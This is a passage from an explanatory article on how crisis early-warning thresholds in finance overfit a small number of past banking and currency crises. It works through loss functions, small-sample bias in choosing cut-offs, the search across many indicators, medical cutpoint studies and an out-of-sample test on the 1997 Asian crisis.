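# Overfitting crisis warning thresholds to a few rare events

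## What is a crisis warning threshold, and how many crises is it based on?

A crisis warning threshold is a cut-off that triggers a warning when a measured quantity passes it. In finance, the quantity may be a single indicator, such as private credit relative to GDP, or the probability of a crisis that a statistical model computes from several indicators. Central banks use these thresholds to judge when a financial system is becoming fragile and when banks should build up capital against losses. The public pays for a crisis if the warning comes too late or not at all, while a false warning leads to unnecessary regulation.

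Economists set these cut-offs by finding the value that would best have separated the run-up to past crises from ordinary times, and then apply it to the present. But financial crises are rare, and a cut-off that works well on a few dozen of them may do so partly because of chance features of those cases. AI developers face an extreme version of this problem because they have far fewer incidents to learn from than economists have crises. They have begun to set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards or to restricting a model.

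### From indicator to alarm

The simplest method works on one indicator at a time. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart developed it in the 1990s for currency crises, and Berg and Pattillo tested it in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999). An economist picks an indicator, such as the growth of domestic credit relative to GDP, and a percentile, such as the 80th. The method then issues a warning whenever a country's credit growth is in the top fifth of that country's own record.

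Later work mostly sets the threshold on a probability. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) uses a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has ten indicators, including credit, house prices, investment and the current account. The best threshold on the full data was 0.109, so the model gives a warning when the estimated probability of a coming crisis reaches about 11 percent. That is above the base rate, since fewer than one in ten of the quarters in the data came shortly before a crisis.

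Beutel and colleagues defined "shortly before" as 5 to 12 quarters before a crisis, because nobody can name the exact quarter in which a banking system will fail. Britain's crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, so an alarm for Britain counts as correct if it falls from the third quarter of 2004 through the second quarter of 2006. This window gives policymakers at least a year to act but is still close enough to the crisis for the indicators to be informative. They excluded the four quarters just before the crisis from the data, because those quarters belong neither to the window nor to calm times, and they also excluded the quarters of the crisis itself. Berg and Pattillo, who worked with monthly data, counted an alarm as correct if a currency crisis followed within 24 months.

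### The two-by-two table

Once the window is fixed, every remaining quarter in every country is either a pre-crisis quarter or a calm one, and in each of them there either was an alarm or there was not. That gives four possible outcomes. For the logit model of Beutel and colleagues, fitted to the full data and scored on the same data, the counts are these:

| | Pre-crisis quarters | Calm quarters |
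|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 119 (correct alarms) | 297 (false alarms) |
| No alarm | 52 (missed crises) | 1,312 (correct silences) |
| Total | 171 | 1,609 |

The missed-crisis rate is the share of pre-crisis quarters without an alarm, which is 52 out of 171, or 30.4 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of calm quarters with an alarm, which is 297 out of 1,609, or 18.5 percent. Raising the threshold produces fewer alarms in both pre-crisis and calm quarters, so it increases the missed-crisis rate and reduces the false-alarm rate.

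The table counts quarters, so if the alarm goes off in six of the eight quarters before a crisis, that one crisis adds six correct alarms and two "missed crises". A missed-crisis rate of 30 percent means that the alarm stayed off in 30 percent of pre-crisis quarters, not that 30 percent of the crises came without warning. Similarly, the false-alarm rate is the share of calm quarters in which the alarm went off, not the chance that a given alarm is false. That rate was under 19 percent, but only 119 of the 416 alarms (about 29 percent) were correct, because there are more than nine calm quarters for every pre-crisis one.

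### Two loss functions

Choosing a threshold requires deciding how bad it is to miss a crisis relative to raising a false alarm. Researchers express this with a preference parameter, μ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a policymaker gives to missing a crisis. They use two versions of this approach, which give different numbers for the same performance.

Beutel and colleagues weighted the two error rates directly. Write m for the missed-crisis rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The rate-based loss is then

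L = μm + (1 − μ)f.

A policymaker without any model could sound the alarm always, which misses nothing and costs 1 − μ, or never, which costs μ. She would pick the cheaper of the two, and a model is worth having only if it beats that. Relative usefulness measures by how much it does:

U = 1 − L / min(μ, 1 − μ).

A score of 1 means no errors, 0 means no better than always or never sounding the alarm, and a negative score means worse than that. Beutel and colleagues use μ = 0.5 as their baseline. With that value, the figures in the table give L = 0.5 × 0.304 + 0.5 × 0.185 = 0.244. The policymaker without a model would have a loss of 0.5, so U = 1 − 0.244 / 0.5 = 0.511.

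At μ = 0.5, the halves cancel and the formula simplifies to U = (1 − m) − f, which is the share of pre-crisis quarters caught minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is 69.6 percent minus 18.5 percent, or 51.1 percent.

Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, used a frequency-weighted loss instead. It multiplies each error rate by how common its class is. With P₁ for the share of pre-crisis quarters in the data and P₂ for the share of calm ones,

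L = μmP₁ + (1 − μ)fP₂ and U = 1 − L / min(μP₁, (1 − μ)P₂).

They set μ at 0.8. Their policymaker treats an alarm as a call for an internal investigation, which does little harm if it finds nothing, and so worries more about missing a crisis. (They also report an absolute usefulness, which is the loss without a model minus the loss with it. Relative usefulness is that difference as a share of the most that a perfect model could save.)

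Applied to the table above, with its 119, 297, 52 and 1,312, the two functions give the following scores for relative usefulness:

| | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-based loss | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| Frequency-weighted loss | −1.04 | 0.26 |

The alarms and the crises are identical in all four cases. In practice, a policymaker with a different μ would also move the threshold, so the negative scores do not mean the model is bad. But the comparison shows that readers can compare a usefulness of 0.5 from one study with 0.3 from another only if they know which loss function and μ each study used.

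A policymaker using the frequency-weighted loss with μ = 0.8 would accept four false alarms to avoid missing one pre-crisis quarter, the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. One using the rate-based loss with μ = 0.5 would accept more than nine, because each missed quarter is one of only 171 while each false alarm is one of 1,609. The first policymaker is therefore less averse to missing crises than the second, although the μ values suggest the opposite. Beutel and colleagues note that the two functions are equivalent as long as the underlying frequency of crises stays constant, and that one can convert between them. With the class shares in this table, 0.8 on the frequency-weighted scale corresponds to about 0.30 on the rate-based one.

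Berg and Pattillo used no preference parameter. Following the original method, they chose for each indicator the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the share of pre-crisis months caught. An indicator with a ratio of 1 or more is useless. For the table above, the ratio would be 0.185 / 0.696, or 0.27. But this measure can favor a threshold so high that it misses nearly all pre-crisis periods. A threshold that catches 5 percent of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, has a better ratio of 0.20.

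### In-sample, out-of-sample and overfitting

The score of 0.511 is an in-sample result, because the same 1,780 quarters were used to estimate the model, choose the threshold and evaluate both. For an out-of-sample result, the researcher fits the model on part of the data and evaluates it only on the rest. The threshold also has to be chosen from the data used for fitting, since nobody knows at the time of a decision which threshold will turn out best.

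Overfitting makes the two results diverge. Any set of past crises contains some regularities that will recur and some that are coincidences. A method flexible enough to fit the coincidences looks more accurate in-sample but does worse on new cases. Beutel and colleagues found this in several machine-learning models, whose nearly perfect in-sample scores fell to about zero on later data.

A nearly perfect score should arouse suspicion. Suppose, as Beutel and colleagues do in one illustration, that half of all cases have a true crisis probability of 80 percent and the other half have one of 20 percent. Someone who knew each case's probability and sounded the alarm for every case in the first half would still miss 20 percent of the crises and raise false alarms in 20 percent of the calm cases. The relative usefulness of these alarms at μ = 0.5 would be 0.6. No method could do better on such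 data in the long run, because the remaining errors are due to chance.

### How many crises there are to learn from

The fewer crises a threshold is based on, the more its fit could be due to coincidence. Besides the three studies already introduced, *Early Warning System* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) is a useful comparison because it applies the same method to currency crises and to banking crises, which are rarer.

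| Study | Crises | Countries | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Pattillo | up to 70 currency crises | 23 | 17 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 87 currency crises, 29 banking crises | 25 | 24 |
| Holopainen and Sarlin | 15 banking crises | 15 | 14 |
| Beutel and colleagues | 22 banking crises | 15 | 10 |

For banking crises, the number of indicators comes close to the number of crises. Holopainen and Sarlin had 14 indicators for 15 crises. Goldstein and colleagues found banking crises harder to predict than currency crises, partly, they suggest, because recurring patterns are harder to detect in the smaller sample. The total number of crises also overstates how much data there is for some indicators. Berg and Pattillo had the real exchange rate for all 70 of their crises, but the real interest rate for only 38 and the ratio of lending to deposit rates for 29.

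Studies often describe their data by the number of observations, which makes the data look much richer than the number of crises would. Beutel and colleagues had 171 pre-crisis quarters, but these came from 22 crises. Their window runs from 12 to 5 quarters before each crisis, so a full window has eight quarters. The data cover the full window for 21 of the crises, which gives 168 quarters. The other three quarters come from the British crisis of 1973, because the British data begin in 1972 and miss most of its window.

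Eight successive quarters in one country provide far less evidence than eight separate tests, because credit and house prices move slowly relative to their long-run trends. If credit in Spain is far above its trend in one quarter, it will almost certainly be far above it in the next, and both quarters precede the same crisis. When k observations all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average carries as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent observations. If ρ were 0.9, the eight quarters of a window would carry as much information as 1.1 independent ones, so a threshold that catches all eight would in effect have been right once.

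The 22 episodes are not independent. Five began in 1991, in Finland, France, Britain, Italy and Sweden. Eight more began during the global financial crisis, between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. Thirteen came before that crisis, and one, Italy's of 2011, came after. By calendar year, 15 began before 2008, because the British and American crises started in late 2007. Countries that have crises at the same time do so partly because of a shared shock, and their indicators tend to rise together in the years before it. An indicator that happened to be high across the rich world in 2005 would therefore seem to have predicted eight separate crises, even though they were all part of one global event.

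There is no agreed way to count the independent cases among these 22 crises. Grouping those that began within about two years of each other reduces them to eight: 1973–74, 1978, 1987–88, 1991, 1997, 2001, 2007–09 and 2011. This surely combines some unrelated crises, as there is little reason to think that the American and Norwegian crises of 1988 were a single event. The true figure is probably between eight and 22.

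The difference greatly affects how far one can trust the rates in the two-by-two table. By the usual formula for a proportion, a missed-crisis rate of 30 percent from 171 independent observations has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The margin is about 19 points with 22 observations and about 32 with eight, though the formula is unreliable for a sample that small. These margins cover only sampling error for a threshold chosen in advance. They do not account for the economist having picked the threshold because it did well on these same crises.

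Beutel and colleagues accounted for the dependence when they estimated the uncertainty of their scores. They built 1,000 artificial datasets by drawing blocks of eight consecutive quarters, each containing all 15 countries, to preserve the links over time and between countries. The 90 percent band around the usefulness of 0.511 ran from 0.294 to 0.655. On that evidence, the model has some value in-sample, but it could remove anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds of the avoidable loss.

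### Whether larger databases help

Much longer lists of crises exist. The widest current one, Laeven and Valencia's *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (2026), records 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. Thirteen of the 164 are new since the 2020 edition. Baron and Dieckelmann's *Historical Banking Crises* (2019) goes back to 1870 and covers 47 countries. For Europe, the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole, has the *European financial crises database* (2023), which combines an index of financial stress with the judgement of national and European authorities. Beutel and colleagues took 19 of their 22 crises from an earlier edition of this database and added three from the United States and Japan.

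The 164 crises amount to considerably fewer than 164 independent cases. Laeven and Valencia write that banking crises are rarely confined to one country, because they come from common shocks or spread across borders. Their record shows waves of crises in Latin America in the early 1980s, in the successor states of the Soviet Union, and in Mexico and Asia in the 1990s. The 2008 wave stands out for how many countries it hit and how many of them were rich. Many of the crises also had different causes. Most of the 13 new ones followed shocks from outside the financial sector, especially the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014 and hit producers such as Angola, Chad and Azerbaijan. There is no obvious reason for a threshold on domestic credit to work for these crises.

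What counts as a crisis also depends on cut-offs. Laeven and Valencia require signs of serious distress in the banking system and significant government intervention, which normally means that a government used at least three of six measures. One is liquidity support of at least 5 percent of banks' deposits and foreign liabilities. When Credit Suisse failed in 2023, the Swiss National Bank's support came to 4.5 percent, and the episode is not in the database. Laeven and Valencia say that these cut-offs rest on judgement. A few doubtful cases can matter in a sample of 15 or 22 crises, though they hardly matter in one of 164. When Beutel and colleagues reran their models on an older edition of the Laeven and Valencia list, their results changed more than in any other check they made.

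The need for data on the indicators reduces the number of usable crises the most. A crisis cannot help fit a threshold on house prices if nobody recorded house prices in that country in the years before it. Beutel and colleagues wanted to include the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on interest and repayments, because earlier research had found that it predicted crises well. Their series for it began in 1980 at the earliest and did not cover Ireland. Including it would have removed about 400 of their 1,801 observations, the Irish crisis of 2008, and five of the 13 crises from before the global financial crisis, so they left it out.

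## Why does the best-fitting threshold look better than it is?

A threshold's score on past crises is partly merit and partly luck. Some crises happened to follow unusually high readings of the indicator, and some calm periods happened to have low ones. If an economist fixes the cut-off before looking at the data, the effects of luck cancel out on average. But an economist who tries every cut-off and keeps the one that scores best will tend to choose one whose score was raised by luck. That score then overstates how well the cut-off will do on new crises. This happens even with a single indicator and no statistical model.

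### An indicator with no information

The error is easiest to calculate for an indicator that has nothing to do with crises. Suppose there are n crises and n calm episodes, with one reading of the indicator for each. The economist has decided in advance that high readings mean danger, and tries every possible cut-off. She scores each one by the share of crises caught minus the false-alarm rate, which is the relative usefulness at μ = 0.5 under the rate-based loss. The true score of every cut-off is 0, because readings above it are just as common in calm times as before crises. Yet the best score she finds will on average be

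(4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / (2n),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items out of 2n. For ten crises and ten calm episodes this comes to 0.23, and for 40 of each it comes to 0.13.

With two crises (C) and two quiet episodes (Q), we can work out the average best score by hand. Because the indicator is useless, the six possible orders of the episodes, from highest reading to lowest, are equally likely: CCQQ, CQCQ, CQQC, QCCQ, QCQC and QQCC. As the cut-off moves down past each episode, a running count goes up by 1 for a crisis and down by 1 for a quiet episode. The cut-off's score at each point is half the count. In the order CCQQ the count peaks at 2, so the best cut-off has a perfect score of 1. The count peaks at 1 in the next three orders and never rises above 0 in the last two. The average peak is 5/6, so the average best score is 5/12, or about 0.42.

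The same reasoning works for any n. The running count is a random walk with n steps up and n steps down, so it starts and ends at 0. The best score is the walk's highest point divided by n, and we still need to find the average height of that point.

We can count how many of the C(2n, n) possible orders reach a given height r by swapping crises and quiet episodes in each such order after the count first reaches r. The original count falls by r from that point to return to 0, so the altered count rises by r and ends at 2r, with n + r steps up and n − r steps down. Every walk with those numbers of steps must pass r on its way to 2r, and undoing the swap gives back exactly one of the original orders. The number of orders that reach r is therefore C(2n, n + r), and the chance of reaching it is C(2n, n + r) / C(2n, n).

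The average peak is the sum of these chances for r from 1 to n, because a walk that peaks at 3, for example, is counted in the first three terms. The numbers C(2n, k) for k from 0 to 2n add up to 4ⁿ and are symmetric around the middle one, C(2n, n), so those above the middle add up to (4ⁿ − C(2n, n))/2. Dividing by C(2n, n) gives the average peak, and dividing again by n gives the formula.

The average also hides a wide spread, since some samples are much luckier than others. The chance that the best cut-off on a useless indicator scores at least 0.4 comes from the same count of orders:

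| Crises, with as many calm episodes | Average best score | Chance of 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 4% |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| 160 | 0.07 | practically zero |

Except in the smallest samples, the average error is close to 0.89/√n − 1/(2n), where n is the number of crises. The first term dominates, so the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of n, and four times as many crises reduce it by a little less than half. With ten crises the error is 0.23, and reducing it to a tenth of that would take about 1,400 crises and as many calm episodes.

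A simulation with a crisis model gives much the same result. In *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) generated random data in which the explanatory variables had no connection with the events and an event had a 50% chance of occurring in every period. They fitted a probit model, which is similar to a logit, and picked the best threshold. The true usefulness was zero, but the in-sample absolute usefulness was 0.03 with 100 observations, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.0018 with 10,000. On that scale a perfect model would score 0.25 at μ = 0.5, and the formula above predicts averages of 0.029, 0.010 and 0.003. Each of their figures comes from a single simulated dataset, so chance could easily explain the lower value for the largest sample. They write that the best threshold reflects the best possible outcome instead of the most likely one.

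Real data contain many more calm episodes than crises, but this only partly solves the problem. Even with unlimited calm episodes, which would let us know the false-alarm rate at each cut-off exactly, a useless indicator's best score would still average 0.18 with ten crises, because the number of crises it catches at each cut-off would depend on luck.

The average score also depends heavily on what counts as a case. If the 171 pre-crisis quarters and 1,609 calm quarters in Beutel and colleagues' data were all independent, the best threshold on a single useless indicator would score about 0.05 on average, which is small enough to ignore. If each of their 22 crises counted as one case and there were unlimited calm episodes, the average would be 0.13. With only eight independent crises, it would be 0.20. Even these figures are somewhat low, because successive calm quarters are not independent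 either.

All of this assumes that the economist knew beforehand whether high or low readings signal danger. That is reasonable for credit, but less so for indicators such as the current account or the real interest rate, where one could argue for either direction. If she also uses the data to choose the direction, the average best score for ten crises and ten calm episodes rises from 0.23 to 0.34. Trying several indicators and keeping the best raises it further.

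### When the indicator has some value

The error is smaller for an indicator that does predict some crises, which is the more relevant case because nobody would use an indicator they believed to be useless. Suppose that of ten crises, five always have higher readings than every other episode, while the other five are mixed at random among ten calm episodes. The best cut-off is then just below the top group, where it catches half of the crises without any false alarms, for a true score of 0.5. Lowering it further lowers the true score, because each additional 10 percent of calm episodes above the cut-off brings in, on average, only another 5 percent of the crises.

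In the sorted list, the running count now climbs immediately to 5, leaving five steps up and ten steps down in random order. The count rises above 5 only if, at some point further down, the cut-off has passed more of the remaining crises than calm episodes, as happens when a crisis comes directly below the top group. The same reflection argument gives an average peak of 5.65, so the best cut-off will appear to score 0.565 on average. This is an overstatement of 0.065, compared with an overstatement of 0.23 for the useless indicator.

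The overstatement is smaller when the indicator is informative because most cut-offs are then clearly worse than the best one, and luck would have to make up the difference for them to fit best. With a useless indicator, all cut-offs are equally good, so luck alone determines which one fits best. When the indicator is informative, the overstatement also shrinks faster than 1/√n as the sample grows. With 40 crises, 20 of them in the top group, and 40 calm episodes, it falls to 0.021, about a third of its size with ten crises.

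However, unlike with the useless indicator, if chance moves the cut-off away from its best position, the economist gets a worse alarm as well as an inflated score. In this example, whenever the fitted cut-off lies below some of the calm episodes, its in-sample score is more than 0.5 but its true score on new cases is less than 0.5. Sarlin and von Schweinitz found both effects in a simulation with three explanatory variables, only one of which mattered. In small samples, in-sample usefulness was too high and out-of-sample usefulness too low, and the two converged as the number of observations grew from 100 to 10,000.

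Searching for the best cut-off overstates the performance of the weakest indicators most, which makes poor and good indicators look more alike. An economist cannot correct for this by subtracting a standard amount, because the right amount depends on how good the indicator really is, which is what she is trying to find out.

### Why the cut-off itself moves

The score is one output of the fitting and the cut-off is another, and the cut-off is usually the less reliable of the two. Consider the following invented readings for credit relative to GDP, in percentage points above its long-run trend:

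| | Readings |
|---|---|
| Before five crises | 16, 14, 12, 6, 1 |
| In ten calm episodes | 11, 9, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0, −1, −3 |

An alarm at 12 or more catches three of the five crises with no false alarms, for a score of 0.6. The runner-up is an alarm at 6 or more, which catches four crises but goes off in three of the ten calm episodes, for a score of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The economist therefore sets the threshold at 12.

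Now one more crisis occurs, after a reading of 7. The threshold of 12 catches three of the six crises, and its score drops to 0.5. The threshold of 6 catches five of the six, and its score rises to 0.53, making it the new best-fitting threshold. The best score has fallen only from 0.6 to 0.53, but the threshold has halved. A country with credit 9 points above trend was classified as safe and is now classified as at risk, though nothing about that country has changed.

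Redating an existing crisis can also change which threshold fits best. Suppose historians decide that the third crisis began two years earlier than first thought, when credit was 7 points above trend instead of 12. There are again only five crises, now with readings of 16, 14, 7, 6 and 1. The threshold of 12 now catches two of them and scores 0.4, while the threshold of 6 still scores 0.5, so 6 is again the best-fitting threshold. Such revisions are fairly common because the start of a banking crisis is a matter of judgement.

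The threshold jumps because several very different cut-offs had nearly the same score. With five crises, each one accounts for 0.2 of the score, which is twice the gap between the best and second-best cut-offs. When the true score curves smoothly around its best cut-off, the typical error in the fitted cut-off shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes about eight times as many crises.

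Sarlin and von Schweinitz showed how much a threshold can move. They rebuilt an existing model of systemic financial crises in 28 countries and re-estimated it every quarter from 2005 to 2009, choosing the best threshold each time. With μ at 0.8, the threshold on the estimated probability appeared to range from 13 to 28 percent, partly because the estimated probabilities themselves changed. But a country that stayed at 20 percent would still have been above the threshold at some dates and below it at others. Sarlin and von Schweinitz ask how anyone could persuade a policymaker to act on such a change when conditions in the country had stayed the same. They prefer thresholds derived from the policymaker's preferences alone.

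### Evidence from medicine

Doctors face the same problem when they turn a blood test or a questionnaire into a yes-or-no diagnosis, but they have far more patients to study than economists have crises. A researcher can gather thousands of patients, treat the results for the whole group as the truth, draw small samples from the group, and measure the error of a cut-off fitted to each sample. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues warned in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (2008) that choosing cut-offs from the data can make a test look more accurate than it is, and later work has measured the effect for depression questionnaires.

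Bhandari and colleagues (2021) drew samples of 100 to 1,000 participants from a larger dataset for one such questionnaire, in which the best cut-off was a score of 11 or more. In samples of 100, the cut-off that looked best ranged from 5 to 17, and only 30 percent of the samples identified 11. In samples of 1,000, it still ranged from 8 to 13, and 71 percent identified 11. The tenfold increase in sample size narrowed the range from 12 points to 5, which is close to what the cube-root rule predicts.

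The same samples also show the error in the score. Medical researchers report sensitivity, which corresponds to the share of crises caught, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. In samples of 100, Bhandari and colleagues found that sensitivity was on average 6.5 percentage points too high, while specificity was 1.3 points too low. The net overstatement of the score used in this section is therefore 5.2 points. A second simulation, *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), did the same for a widely used questionnaire with nine items. Adding the two errors in each study gives these net overstatements, in percentage points:

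| Participants per sample | Bhandari and colleagues | Nine-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

These errors are modest, and they shrink faster than the square root of the sample size grows, as expected for tests that do detect depression. For a useless test on 50 ill and 50 healthy people, the formula gives 11.6 points, and it would give more if fewer than half were ill. The 5 to 7 points are not a reliable guide to the error for financial crises, because even the smallest medical samples had 100 separate people, and banking-crisis studies have far fewer separate crises.

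Cancer research provides a closer parallel, because the researchers often did not know whether the marker had any value. Many of them used the minimum P-value method, in which the researcher tries each observed value of a tumour marker as a cutpoint, tests whether patients above and below it survive equally long, and reports the cutpoint with the smallest P-value. (A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the marker were useless, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.) Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) criticised this method in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. Altman (1998) criticised it again in a letter to the *British Journal of Cancer*, *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*. He explained that the method declares a useless marker significant about 40 percent of the time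 instead of 5 percent, and that a reported P-value of 0.002 is equivalent to a corrected one of 0.05. When he corrected the P-values of two markers in a then-recent breast cancer study, they rose from 0.0224 to 0.29 and from 0.0028 to 0.06, so neither was significant.

Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, tested the method on 109 breast cancer patients in Freiburg. The marker was the S-phase fraction, the share of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. The best cutpoint was 10.7 percent, and patients above it had an estimated 2.4 times the risk of relapse or death as those below. The P-value was 0.007, but correcting for the search raised it to 0.123. They then shuffled the marker values at random among the patients, which destroyed any real connection with survival, and searched for the best cutpoint again. They did this a hundred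 times and got 44 significant results. None of the hundred estimates was near the true effect of zero, because the search always found some cutpoint that separated the patients.

Simulations by Holländer and colleagues also confirm that the problem fades as the marker becomes more informative. They created 1,000 datasets of 100 patients for each strength of effect and checked how often the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect. For a useless marker, it did so only 60 percent of the time. When patients above the true cutpoint had about 1.6 times the risk of the others, it did so 94 percent of the time. In *A simulation study of cross-validation for selecting an optimal cutpoint*, Faraggi and Simon (1996) estimated that the relative risk was overstated by about 10 percent, so the bias is not always large.

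Researchers have been warned against this practice for thirty years. In *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, a review of diagnostic studies, Arredondo Montero (2025) found that they still frequently derive a threshold and evaluate it on the same patients, and seldom acknowledge the bias. Reviewers who check such studies for bias often miss it because they assume the threshold was fixed in advance.

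Cancer researchers could see that the cutpoints were unstable because many groups studied the same markers in different patients. Altman and colleagues counted 19 different cutpoints for the S-phase fraction in the breast cancer literature, some of which researchers had used only because they gave the best result in a particular dataset. For another marker, the protein cathepsin-D, Holländer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 12 studies used 12 different cutpoints. Polley (2021) suggests that the lack of reproducible cutpoints may be one reason so few published biomarkers have come into wider clinical use. When the American Society of Clinical Oncology updated its advice on tumour markers in 2001, it recommended neither the S-phase fraction nor cathepsin-D for judging the outlook of breast cancer patients.

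## How much false success comes from trying many indicators?

The calculations so far assumed that the economist has one indicator and searches only for its cut-off. In practice she has a list of candidates. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart started with 15 for currency crises, and later studies used between 10 and 24. Each candidate adds another chance of a lucky fit, so the success of the best-performing indicator tends to owe more to luck than the success of a single indicator would.

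### The best of 15 useless indicators

With ten crises and ten calm episodes, the best cut-off on a useless indicator scored 0.23 on average and had an 8 percent chance of scoring 0.5 or more. Suppose the economist fits a cut-off to each of 15 useless, independent indicators. Each has a 91.6 percent chance of scoring below 0.5, so the chance that all 15 do is 0.916¹⁵, or 27 percent. She therefore has a 73 percent chance of finding at least one indicator that seems to remove at least half of the avoidable loss.

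The average works the same way. If a single indicator reaches a score of r/n with probability p, the best of K independent ones reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Adding up these probabilities for r from 1 to n and dividing by n gives the average best score:

| Useless indicators tried | Average best score, 10 crises | Chance of 0.5 or more, 10 crises | Average best score, 40 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
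| 1 | 0.23 | 8% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 35% | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 99% | 0.32 |

Most of the false success comes from the first few indicators. With ten crises, going from one indicator to five adds 0.18 to the average, while going from 15 to 50 adds only 0.09. If the economist also uses the data to choose whether high or low readings of each indicator signal danger, the chance that at least one of the 15 reaches 0.5 rises from 73 to 94 percent.

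Real indicators overlap, which reduces the problem. Bank deposits, credit and the money supply tend to grow together, so trying all three gives less chance of a false success than trying three unrelated series. If the 15 indicators were five groups of three identical series, the economist would in effect have tried five, and the average best score would be 0.41. For positively correlated indicators, the average best score generally falls between 0.23, the figure for a single indicator, and 0.51, the figure for 15 unrelated ones.

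### Choices that multiply the search

Readers can count the indicators in a published study, but they usually cannot tell how many versions of the other settings the researcher tried. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (2000), Edison rebuilt the system of Kaminsky and her co-authors and explained many of these settings. She wrote that the results depend heavily on the historical period, warning window and data frequency chosen.

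Researchers also choose how to define a crisis. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart combined falls in the exchange rate and losses of foreign reserves into an index, and counted a crisis when the index was more than three standard deviations above its mean. Edison used 2.5 standard deviations because this picked out more crises and came closer to the dates Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart had reported. She called the figure somewhat arbitrary. Frankel and Rose, whose rival model used annual data, required a currency to lose at least 25 percent of its value in a year. Berg and Pattillo found that, by this definition, none of the countries in the Asian crisis had a crisis in 1997, because their currencies fell too late in the year.

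Von Schweinitz (2013) notes in *Modelling Macroeconomic Risk* that Kaminsky and Reinhart's warning window for banking crises ran from 12 months before the outbreak to 12 months after it. An alarm could therefore come a year after the crisis began and still count as correct.

Researchers also have to decide how to express each variable. Broad money relative to reserves can be expressed as a level or a growth rate, and the real exchange rate as a deviation from a trend or from an earlier average. Alessi and Detken, who studied booms in asset prices, turned 18 variables into 89 indicators in this way. The choice of countries could also bias the results. Edison noted that samples usually include only countries that have had at least one crisis, though she expected the bias to be small in a large and varied sample.

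If the crisis definition, the window, the detrending, the lags, the countries and the start date each have three reasonable options, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible versions of the same study. Most would give similar results, so they count as far fewer than 729 independent attempts. But a researcher who tries even a handful and keeps the best one adds to the overstatement, and the two-by-two table of the final version doesn't show that the others were tried.

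Trying many indicators can produce false success without anyone intending it. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, point out that this happens when several researchers independently try different predictors and only the significant results are published.

### A test on the Asian crisis

The Asian crisis of 1997 allowed economists to test models on crises their designers had not seen. Berg and Pattillo thought such a test was necessary because, with few past crises and many potential predictors, a search through specifications could easily produce spurious success. They asked how well each of three models proposed before 1997 would have prepared someone using it in late 1996.

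Berg and Pattillo first tried to reproduce the results of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart with the same 20 countries and years. The original study had found 12 of its 15 indicators informative, meaning that their noise-to-signal ratio was below 1. Berg and Pattillo found only eight. The four that failed in the rerun were industrial production, stock prices, the terms of trade and the gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates. The ratio for stock prices was 0.47 in the original and 1.81 in the rerun.

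The method was the same, so the differences must have come from the data. Berg and Pattillo could not match 14 of the original 76 crisis dates, although they followed the published definition. The International Monetary Fund had also revised some of its statistics, and the two teams had separately corrected errors in them. When Berg and Pattillo replaced five European countries with eight emerging economies and ended the sample in April 1995, they again found eight informative indicators, but not the same eight. The terms of trade returned with a ratio of 0.93, and the money multiplier (the ratio of broad money to the central bank's money) dropped out.

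A ratio below 1 is a weak standard. At a threshold fixed in advance, a useless indicator has roughly even odds of having a ratio below 1, so about seven of 15 useless indicators would pass. The size of the ratio is more informative. The real exchange rate had a ratio of 0.19 in the original study, 0.24 in the rerun and 0.25 with the new countries, so its alarms were at least four times as frequent in pre-crisis months as in calm ones. An indicator that does this well on all three versions of the data is unlikely to have succeeded because of chance patterns in just one of them.

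To make forecasts, Berg and Pattillo combined the informative indicators into a single measure, as Kaminsky had done, weighting each indicator that was giving a signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. They estimated the probability of a crisis at each level of the measure from how often a crisis had followed within 24 months. They fitted the data only through April 1995, because someone working in April 1997, three months before Thailand devalued, could not yet have known whether a crisis would follow within 24 months of any month after April 1995.

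The forecasts covered 23 countries from May 1995 to December 1996. With an alarm at an estimated probability of 25 percent, the results were as follows:

| | In-sample | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis months with an alarm | 501 of 1,229 (41%) | 31 of 122 (25%) |
| Calm months with an alarm | 841 of 5,631 (15%) | 52 of 338 (15%) |
| Alarms followed by a crisis | 37% | 37% |
| Other months followed by a crisis | 13% | 24% |
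| Relative usefulness (rate-based, μ = 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.10 |

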